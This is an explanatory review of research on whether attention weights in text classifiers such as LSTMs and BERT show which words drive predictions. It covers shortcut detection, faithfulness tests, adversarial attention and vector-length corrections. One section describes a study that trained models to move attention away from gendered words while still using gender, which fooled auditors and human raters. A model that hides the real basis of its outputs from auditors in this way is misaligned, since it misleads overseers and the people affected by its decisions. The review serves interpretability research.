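# Attention weights as a guide to robust features: keyword extraction, feature attribution and out-of-domain accuracy

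## From attention weights to a claim about new domains

Attention is a component of neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. It combines information from many positions in the sequence, using a weight for each position to set how much that position contributes. It is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the model already computes them for every prediction, so researchers have often read them as a record of the words a model relies on. Some also use the weights to find words that a text classifier should not rely on, then hide or penalise those words, expecting the classifier to make fewer mistakes on text from a new source. That expectation depends on several assumptions, each of which could be wrong independently of the others.

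### How attention works

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the version of attention that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, each of these vectors yields three more: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights, and the weights then mix the values. To update one position, the network takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position, a single number that grows as the two vectors align. It divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the resulting scores s_1, …, s_n into attention weights:

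α_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The new content for the position is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions as rows, the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Attention divides the dot products by √d_k because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients, which the network uses to learn, almost vanish.

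*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the short film review "Spielberg is a good director" as an example. Suppose, with invented figures, that one position's query scores 2 against "Spielberg" and "good", 1 against "director" and 0 against "is" and "a". The softmax gives "Spielberg" and "good" a weight of 0.38 each, "director" 0.14, and "is" and "a" 0.05 each. If the score for "good" dropped to 0, the weight of "Spielberg" would rise to 0.56 even though its own score had not changed, because the weights must sum to 1.

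An attention head is one such computation. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned way of forming queries, keys and values, then joined their outputs. The part of the network that reads the input has six of these layers, and each layer also has a small network that transforms each position separately.

BERT, the model behind many of the experiments in this field, is a larger version of the same construction. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, built a base version with 12 layers of 12 heads and a large version with 24 layers of 16. They put a special token, [CLS], which stands for no word, in front of every input. Through attention, the layers add information from the other positions to this token's vector, and the final vector C serves as a summary of the whole text. A classification layer with a weight matrix W then computes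 softmax(CWᵀ), which for a film review gives one probability for "positive" and one for "negative". BERT first learns from unlabelled text, and fine-tuning on labelled examples then adjusts all its parameters, including W, to the task.

*MaxPoolBERT* (2025) states that in this arrangement the [CLS] token has to carry all the necessary information from the input to the classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents [CLS] classification as the BERT paradigm, but calls the token a suboptimal bottleneck. The arrangement also explains why people who want word scores from BERT so often look at the last layer's attention weights from [CLS] to the other tokens. For an input of eight tokens, the base model computes 9,216 attention weights, 64 in each of its 144 heads, and 96 of these are the last layer's [CLS] weights.

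### How weights came to stand for importance

Researchers have read attention weights as a measure of importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, wanted a translation system that did not have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. Their system computes a new weighted sum over the source words for each word it produces, and they wrote that the weight "reflects the importance" of a source position in generating the next word. They plotted the weights as greyscale grids and remarked that the alignments agreed well with intuition. In one grid, the French "zone" aligns with the English "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic", which then align with the next French words in reverse order.

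For translation that is a fairly strong check, since a bilingual reader knows which word translates which. A sentiment classifier allows no comparable check, because its output is a single label that doesn't translate any word in the review. Researchers still interpreted classifiers' weights in the same way. Many of the early heat maps, where darker shades mark higher weights, came from hierarchical attention networks, which classify documents by applying attention to words and then to sentences. *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017) says that the weights of such a network give insight into its decisions, in contrast to black-box methods. *Paying Attention to Attention* (2018) makes the stronger claim that showing the influential text explains the prediction. Vaswani and colleagues were more careful, and listed more interpretable models as a possible side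 benefit of their design.

*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide for newcomers, connects heat maps with robustness by saying that they can give insight into whether a model exploits undesirable correlations in its data. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already disputed the assumption that highly weighted words are responsible for a model's output. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports the disagreement but still describes the weights as a direct indication of what is most important to a model.

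### Good, Spielberg and the new domain

In the five-word review, "good" is a genuine token because its meaning bears on the correct label. Wang and colleagues describe such tokens causally, as ones that affect the label. "Spielberg" is a spurious token, or shortcut, if the director's name occurs mostly in favourable reviews in the training data. The name then correlates with the label without determining it, and the correlation may not hold in other data.

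Wang and colleagues give an example of how such a shortcut might do harm. A reviewer calls Spielberg a great spinner of a yarn but complains that this time he failed to deliver, and the classifier predicts "positive". They attribute the error to the name. But the review also contains the word "great", so the error alone doesn't show which word caused it. Finding out would require a further test, such as replacing the name and running the classifier again.

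A feature is robust if its relation to the label holds in domains outside the training data. "Good" is probably robust, since it expresses praise in reviews of films, restaurants and toasters. But a token can be genuine without being robust. "Delicious" is genuine in a restaurant review and nearly useless for judging films. "Predictable" is negative in a review of a thriller and positive in a review of a thermostat, yet it is genuine in both because it conveys the sentiment through its meaning.

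Out-of-domain accuracy measures success on the same task with data from another source, such as the share of kitchen equipment reviews that a classifier trained on film reviews labels correctly. Out-of-distribution detection has a different goal, which is to recognise inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a classifier that has a class for news about the company Apple. A sentence about eating an apple for breakfast contains the keyword but belongs to none of the classes, so the classifier should show low confidence. A sentence reporting a statement by Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive in the example, belongs in the class even though it lacks the word "Apple" and his name never occurs in the training data. Dependence on the keyword can cause errors in both cases, but a method that lowers confidence on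 the breakfast sentence does not necessarily help the classifier label the Tim Cook sentence correctly.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Suppose the classifier labels the Spielberg review positive, and two heat maps meant to explain the label highlight different words, "good" in the first and "Spielberg" in the second. If the classifier's output in fact depends on the name, the second map is the accurate one, even though most readers would prefer the first because it matches how they would judge the review themselves.

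Later work has mostly followed the form that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In a companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not the model was right. Their guidelines for testing faithfulness exclude human judgement of the explanation and comparison with words that people have marked as important, since both measure plausibility. They also exclude user performance, and to show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better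 decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

The distinction matters especially to someone looking for shortcuts, because a plausible but unfaithful map would highlight "good" and hide "Spielberg", the name they are trying to find. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations of language models in general can obscure spurious correlations. The thesis lists attention weights among the methods for scoring tokens.

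Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions about it. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the existing tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so an explanation method should not explain them differently. The second is that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them, so its explanations should be similar too. The third, which underlies heat maps, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. It allows a simple erasure test, in which researchers delete the words with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this third assumption, and it does not always fit ordinary language, since the contribution of "good" in "not good" depends on "not".

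*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of interventions on the input within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs of the kind used to train the model. Erasing words from BERT's input shows why the second condition is needed. In pre-training, BERT learns to guess hidden words, most of which are replaced by a special mask symbol, but Devlin and colleagues point out that this symbol does not appear in fine-tuning. If the symbol replaces "Spielberg" in the input to a fine-tuned classifier, the output may change because the name is missing or because the classifier was not fine-tuned on inputs containing the symbol.

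Probably no method can be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, and suggest that a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. They also warn against exempting attention from testing just because it is part of the model. They think the claim that this makes it "inherently interpretable" needs proof.

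### The inference in three steps

The route from an attention weight to better results in a new domain has three steps:

1. A high attention weight marks a token on which the model relies.
2. Some procedure can sort the tokens on which the model relies into robust and spurious ones.
3. Acting on the sorted tokens, for instance by masking the spurious ones, raises out-of-domain accuracy.

MASKER is an example of the full process. It uses attention scores to change how a model is trained, then measures the model's accuracy in other domains. However, Moon and colleagues do little to sort the keywords and treat all the highest-scoring ones as shortcuts.

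An attention weight can be misleading. "Spielberg" receives 0.38, yet deleting the name doesn't change the probability of "positive". The sorting can still be right, because the name is a poor guide to quality. Masking it during training may even raise accuracy on restaurant reviews, since hiding almost any words can make a classifier less dependent on a few of them. An improvement in the new domain therefore doesn't show that the weights were a good guide. A random control, which applies the same procedure to randomly chosen tokens, is needed to tell whether the selection contributed to the improvement.

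If the weights are perfectly faithful and the classifier relies on both "Spielberg" and "good", both words will rank at the top of the list, because a faithful score ranks a shortcut highly when the model uses it. Both words score 0.38, so distinguishing them requires something from outside the model, either data from another domain or a person's knowledge of what the words mean. (Human judgement is appropriate here, though it has no place in testing the scores.) Wang and colleagues compare rankings across datasets and suspect tokens that matter in one but hardly at all in the other. "Spielberg" fits that description when the other dataset consists of restaurant reviews. So does "ambitious", which they count as a genuine token specific to film reviews, and they add a further check to keep such words from being treated as shortcuts. Without that check, the method can mislabel tokens even when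 every weight is right and masking the true shortcuts would have helped.

Even if the attention weights are faithful and the words are sorted without error, accuracy on a new domain may not improve. Masking "Spielberg" at test time has no effect on reviews of kitchen equipment, because the name does not occur in them. Masking it during training forces the classifier to rely on other words, which could be "good" or just as easily the name of another celebrated director. Masking may also reduce accuracy. Moon and colleagues concede that a shortcut can be a useful feature on data like the training data, and Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang that removing spurious correlations sometimes hurts accuracy. If the new domain is DVD reviews, Spielberg's name may accompany praise there as it did in the film reviews, and a classifier that ignores the name would lose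 useful evidence.

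## Does a high attention weight mark a token the prediction depends on?

Keyword selection starts from the assumption that a high attention weight marks a token on which the model relies. Researchers tested that assumption in 2019 and 2020, mostly on recurrent networks, and published under titles as opposed as "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation". Part of the disagreement concerned the word "explanation", which covered three separate claims:

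- The attention weights are the only explanation of a prediction, so no very different set of weights could have led to it.
- They are one possible explanation, and others may exist alongside it.
- They rank the tokens by effect, so removing a highly weighted token changes the prediction more than removing one with a low weight.

Keyword selection relies on the claim about ranking, that tokens with higher attention weights matter more to the prediction. If removing "Spielberg" changes the output and removing "a" does not, a list that puts "Spielberg" first is useful, even if other weights would have produced the same label. If "Spielberg" has the top weight but the output depends on a word further down, masking the top of the list hides the wrong word, whether or not the weights count as one possible explanation.

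### Correlations and alternative weights

Most of the experiments in *Attention is not Explanation* use a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For each word it produces a vector, called a hidden state, that also carries information from the surrounding words. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and a classifier receives the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-way classification tasks, whose texts included single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), whole reviews (IMDB), news articles classified by topic and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained a simpler model with no recurrent layer, in which each vector depends only on its own word.

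Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how far the output moves. The gradient, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed, measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on the order of a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of word pairs.

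On IMDB, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 in the recurrent model, so the two measures ranked just under 70 percent of word pairs in the same order. In the simpler model, τ was about 0.65, or just over 80 percent of pairs. Leave-one-out scores agreed slightly less than gradients with the recurrent model's attention, with a τ of about 0.30. Agreement was lowest on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, with τ between 0.05 and 0.14 for both gradients and leave-one-out scores.

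Low correlations alone would prove little, because other attribution methods also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six such methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (That figure uses Spearman's measure, which usually gives higher values than Kendall's.) But Jain and Wallace also compared leave-one-out scores with gradients, and these agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The sentence-pair task was the one exception.

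Jain and Wallace concede that a text's many unimportant words add noise to τ, and that agreement might be strong for the few highest-ranked words, which are the only ones keyword selection uses. They doubt that noise explains the whole gap, though, because it should have lowered the agreement between leave-one-out and gradients just as much.

In a second set of experiments, they changed only the trained network's attention weights. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had held a very large weight. In one negative film review, the word "waste" originally had a large weight, yet shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

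They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For the same film review, they found adversarial weights that stressed "was" instead of "waste", and the predicted probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. For many texts, the divergence between the original and adversarial weights was close to the 0.69 limit.

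The diabetes task was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the discharge summaries signal the diagnosis with high precision. A strong shortcut affects a classifier in the same way as these words, so attention may be a better guide to the strongest shortcuts than the average correlations imply.

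The alternative weights count against the claim that attention is the only explanation, but they are weaker evidence about ranking. A recurrent network can spread the sentiment of a review across all its hidden states. If every hidden state were identical, any weights that sum to one would give the same weighted sum, even if shuffled.

### Removing items until the label changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the ranking more directly. They trained classifiers of six designs on each of four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions, sorted by topic, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, sorted by rating. The final attention layer weighs sentences in half the designs and words in the other half. The designs also differ in how far information travels between words before the attention layer. A recurrent layer carries it across the whole sequence, a convolutional layer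 carries it only between close neighbours, and the simplest designs have neither.

To remove a word or sentence, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. This erases the item's hidden state but leaves the original text unchanged. They call this test the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, because a ranking could pass it and still misrepresent the importance of the input words.

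Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, as the ranking claim predicts, but the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. For the recurrent models with sentence-level attention, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84 to 90 percent of test texts, depending on the dataset. Repetition is probably part of the reason. A question about sport may contain several sentences that each indicate the topic, so removing any one of them doesn't change the label.

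Serrano and Smith therefore went on removing items from the top of the ranking until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of the two. The gradient here is the rate at which the predicted class's probability rises as the attention weight itself rises. The product has since become known as scaled attention. If h_i is the hidden state of item i, α_i its attention weight, c = Σ α_j h_j the weighted sum and d(c) the probability of the predicted class, then

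scaled attention of item i = α_i · g_i, where g_i = ∂d/∂α_i = ∇d(c) · h_i

The attention weight gives the share of the item's hidden state in the sum, and the gradient gives the effect of each unit of that share on the output. A little algebra shows why removal tests should favour the product. Removing item i and rescaling the rest changes the sum from c to (c − α_i h_i)/(1 − α_i). To a first approximation, the probability of the predicted class then falls by

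α_i / (1 − α_i) · (g_i − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ α_j g_j

In the five-word Spielberg review, the attention weights are 0.38 each for "Spielberg" and "good", 0.14 for "director", and 0.05 each for "is" and "a". The gradients in this example are invented, with g equal to 0.5 for "good", 0.1 for "Spielberg" and "director", and 0 for the rest. Removing "good" lowers the probability of "positive" by about 0.16. Removing "Spielberg" raises it by about 0.09, because most of the name's weight passes to "good". The two words have equal attention weights, but their scaled attention is 0.19 for "good" and 0.04 for "Spielberg". Attention weights are never negative, so a reader cannot tell from the weight alone whether a word supports or opposes the predicted label.

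Removing tokens in order of attention often changed the label after fewer removals than removing them at random, but it often took many more removals than the two orders that used gradients. In each of Serrano and Smith's 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

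The algebra also predicts a weakness in using the gradient alone, since a steep gradient has little effect when its item has almost no weight. In 14 of the 24 models, the item ranked first by gradient changed the label less often than the item ranked first by attention. In all 24, the item ranked first by scaled attention changed the label more often than the item ranked first by attention.

Attention weights identified important words much more reliably when less information had passed between words before the attention layer. When a recurrent layer ran over the whole text and attention covered hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a very large fraction of them before the predicted label changed. With a convolutional layer, the label changed after far fewer removals. In models with neither layer, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and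 Wallace had found the same contrast in their correlations. Attention weights apply to hidden states, so they are a poor guide to the original words once the network has mixed the words together.

None of the four orders is guaranteed to find the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label, because that would mean trying an impractical number of combinations. Still, other orders needed fewer removals than attention did, which shows that attention often failed to put the most influential items first. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe indicator.

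### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing but objected that the shuffled and adversarial weights did not come from any trained model. A network learns its attention layer together with all its other layers, but Jain and Wallace separated the attention weights from the other layers and searched for new weights for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so such a search can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output number, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found its success unsurprising. They added that people offer attention as "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another explanation does not make it false.

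Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four experiments on the same kind of LSTM and six of the same classification tasks. In the first, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value and trained the rest of the network as usual. If a model performs just as well without learned weights, those weights are a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. The F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped both datasets from the later experiments. Jain and Wallace had also found their lowest correlations on the hockey and baseball posts, so some of their most striking evidence came from a task where learned attention weights make little difference.

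In the second experiment, they retrained the ordinary model with eight random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting values, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. On SST the weights changed surprisingly little. On diabetes they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, so the very different adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients look less remarkable. This variation is also a problem for keyword selection, because the top words from one trained model might not be at the top after retraining.

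The third experiment tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately from its neighbours, then combined the results using a weight for each word. They compared weights that the small network learned with three sets fixed in advance: equal weights, weights copied from the trained LSTM, and weights copied from an adversarial model trained in the fourth experiment. The table gives the F1 scores, with the full LSTM in the first two rows.

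| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
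| Word-by-word network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the small network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The margin on SST is too small to be strong evidence, but on diabetes it is 0.054. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode some measure of a token's importance that does not depend on the model. The results are good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the LSTM itself depended on the highly weighted words, because the test measures how useful the words are to a different network. The LSTM also computed its weights from the whole text. It could give "good" a low weight after "not", and so pass on context that the small network cannot otherwise obtain.

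For the fourth experiment they trained adversaries as whole models. Each adversary learned to reproduce the original model's outputs while moving its attention away from the original model's, by minimising

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The first term, the total variation distance, measures the difference between the two models' outputs. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as their attention weights move apart, and λ sets how much this second term counts. A single set of network parameters now had to work for every text, which left much less freedom than a separate search for each one. The outputs drifted further from the original model's as the attention weights moved away from the original weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter judged that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easily the weights can change.

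They still found adversaries on all four datasets. The best adversaries matched the original F1 scores with a divergence of at least 0.4, out of a possible 0.69. The IMDB adversary whose weights went into the small network scored 0.905 as a complete model, about the same as the original, at a divergence of 0.615. Yet the small network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with equal weights.

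Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor score as a sign that adversarial weights are not an equally good explanation. The score also suggests that good accuracy does not guarantee informative weights, since an LSTM with adversarial weights can classify film reviews as well as the original while its attention favours words that are nearly useless as evidence. Ordinary training seems to produce informative weights on these datasets, but the network's design does not require it.

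The reply rebuts the argument that trained attention weights are worthless because other weights exist, and it defends attention as one possible explanation. It does not change the evidence on ranking. It does not contest the correlation gap, and none of its four experiments follows Serrano and Smith in removing highly weighted items to see whether the prediction changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their adversarial models should give pause to researchers who look to attention for one true, faithful interpretation.

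### Training attention away from gendered words

An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses a forbidden feature might check how much attention it pays to the relevant words. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could defeat that check. They mark the forbidden words in each text with a vector m, which is 1 at those words and 0 elsewhere, and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

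R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

The product αᵀm is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty is 0.69λ if these words receive half of all attention and 0.001λ if they receive a thousandth. The model can lower the penalty by moving attention to other words, while the rest of the loss still rewards correct predictions, however the model makes them.

Their main dataset consists of short online biographies of surgeons and other physicians. More than 80 percent of the surgeons are men, and Pruthi and colleagues strengthened the association between gender and profession by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. This made words such as "he" and "Ms." useful shortcuts. A recurrent classifier reached 96.4 percent accuracy with these words and 93.3 percent when the researchers removed or anonymised them. Before any manipulation of the attention weights, the gendered words made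 up 6.5 percent of the text but received 50.3 percent of the attention.

With the penalty at λ = 0.1, attention on the gendered words fell to 0.08 percent and accuracy stayed at 96.4 percent. BERT's average attention from [CLS] to those words also fell, from 13.9 to 0.01 percent, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2 percent, compared with 95.0 percent without the words. Pruthi and colleagues also penalised the single head that attended most to the gendered words, in case an auditor checked each head separately, and accuracy barely changed.

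The manipulated models were more accurate than models without access to gender, which is evidence that they still used it. The gap is only two or three percentage points on the biographies, but a second task provides stronger evidence. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns, so a recurrent model could reach 100 percent accuracy with the pronouns but only 63.3 percent without them. The manipulated recurrent model still reached 100 percent with less than a millionth of a percent of its attention on the pronouns.

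The method did not always work. In a sentiment task, the forbidden words were the whole film review and the permitted words were a random sentence from Wikipedia. The recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9 to about 61 percent, while BERT's stayed at about 91 percent.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models kept using pronouns despite the penalty. In the recurrent network, information about a pronoun passes to neighbouring hidden states before attention is applied. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the network still classified over 99 percent of the Wikipedia biographies correctly. A simpler model applies attention directly to the word vectors, so information cannot pass between words first, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50 percent. Training had made the pronouns' vectors much longer in that model, so even a tiny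 attention weight added a substantial amount to the weighted sum.

Scaled attention should correct for the lengthened vectors. If the weight is a hundred times smaller and the vector a hundred times longer, the gradient with respect to the weight is a hundred times larger, so the product of weight and gradient stays the same. Scaled attention does not correct for the recurrent network moving information to other positions, because both the weight and the gradient are then attributed to the wrong word.

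To test whether the manipulated attention maps would deceive people, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 occupation predictions from each of three recurrent models, with words highlighted by attention. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, though both models used gender and were about 96 percent accurate. They rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. A third model, trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method, also hid the influence of gender but scored only 1.00, because most of its attention went to a single uninformative word. The students agreed almost perfectly, but three raters are very few.

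The experiment proves that accurate models with misleading attention exist, but it does not measure how often ordinary training produces them. Few people who extract keywords from their own classifier will have deliberately trained its attention to mislead. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied tasks in which the label depends on one small, unknown segment of the input. They showed that ordinary training sometimes produces an accurate model whose attention fails to identify that segment. Training methods that push attention to concentrate on few positions reduced the problem.

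### Which tasks, and which question

Some of the disagreement among these results may arise because they come from different tasks. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) set out to reconcile the conflicting findings, using experiments and human evaluation to work out when attention is interpretable. A survey, *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), reports that they tested text classification, inference between sentences and translation, and found that whether attention is interpretable depends on the type of task.

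Replacing learned attention with equal weights also harms classification less than translation. It lowered the F1 score of Wiegreffe and Pinter's news classifier by 0.004. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments on translation from English to German, it lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 18.5. Sentiment and topic classification, where researchers look for keywords and shortcuts, are thus among the tasks that depend least on informative weights.

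Even when a translation model needs attention, the weights may not fall on the right words. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to the source words that correspond to each translated word, the share of attention on those words fell from 20.6 to 7.0 percent, but the BLEU score fell only to 23.7. On an artificial task of swapping neighbouring symbols, where the correct alignment is known exactly, attention to the right symbol fell from 94.5 to 0.03 percent while accuracy stayed at 99.8 percent. In some of these models, attention had shifted by one or two positions, and the recurrent layer carried the information across.

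According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova asked in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when saliency methods already exist. These methods, the simplest of which uses the gradient, score each input word by its importance to the output. Attention weights measure only how much of each hidden state enters a particular sum inside the network. The two measures may agree, as they largely did in Jain and Wallace's model without a recurrent layer. But someone who wants to rank input words by effect has to show that they agree in the model at hand, or use a method designed for that ranking.

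### Evidence from interventions

Later work on transformers has moved from reading attention weights to changing the attention heads that produce them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this research. The basic experiment is head ablation, in which researchers set one head's output to zero and measure how much worse the model performs. Some researchers substitute the head's average output instead, because the rest of the network may never receive a zero in normal use. Kadem and Zheng report that Paul Michel and colleagues tested all 144 of BERT's heads this way in 2019 and found that most contributed very little to performance.

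Averaging attention over all of BERT's heads therefore counts many heads that hardly affect the output as much as the few that matter. Kadem and Zheng go further and write that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important. This is hard to interpret, because every head's weights sum to one and so have the same average over a given text. The ablation results are clearer, but they concern heads and don't show which words matter, since an essential head may still give its largest weight to a word that has no effect.

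Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention carries a partial but useful signal, and that researchers should use it to form hypotheses and then test them with interventions. They also point out that if two heads perform the same function, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant until someone removes them together. Words can be redundant in the same way. In a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may leave the prediction unchanged, and leave-one-out would then score both near zero even though the classifier relies on them. Some of the disagreement between attention and leave-one-out could therefore come from this flaw in leave-one-out. Serrano and Smith's procedure is less vulnerable because it keeps removing items until the label changes.

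*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention, without intervening on it, in a generative language model instructed not to use a particular word. In the conditions where most violations occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1 percent of the attention when the model violated the instruction and 1.2 percent when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both cases. These averages over heads and layers could conceal a difference in a few of them, but at this level of detail, nearly identical attention preceded opposite outcomes. The paper cautions that attention weights are a routing signal and do not directly indicate what information the model uses.

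## What attention weights leave out in a transformer

In most of the 2019 experiments, a single attention layer fed the classifier directly. A weight in one of BERT's 12 layers is usually much further from the prediction. It multiplies a vector that may be long or short and that usually mixes information from several words. The model then combines the result with information that reached the same position without passing through that head.

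### The length of the vector

A head adds up value vectors, and a large weight on a very short vector adds very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this visible by rewriting a head's output at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW^V + b^V) W^O

Here x_j is the vector at position j as it enters the layer. W^V and b^V turn it into a value, and W^O converts the value back to the vector size used between layers, which gives f(x_j). Position j therefore adds a vector whose length is the weight α_ij times the length of f(x_j). Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, and their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The first token adds a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.4. An attention map shows the first token as four times as important, although the second adds a vector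 five times as long.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in pre-trained BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22 percent of their mean, so the correction is modest for many tokens. It is much larger for [SEP], the separator token that BERT's input format puts at the end of each text. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], so the largest weights on it tended to go with especially short vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06.

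Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated, at 0.06. BERT apparently reduces the influence of very common words by shortening their vectors, which an attention map cannot show. A keyword list based on attention weights alone would therefore tend to rank common words too high.

Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two vectors of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Scaled attention accounts for direction, since the gradient with respect to a weight depends on the whole value vector.

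### Positions that hold several words

A recurrent network mixes information from different words before its attention layer, whereas a transformer mixes it further in every layer. When a head in a later layer gives a large weight to the position of "director", it may be drawing on information from "good" that was added to that position in an earlier layer.

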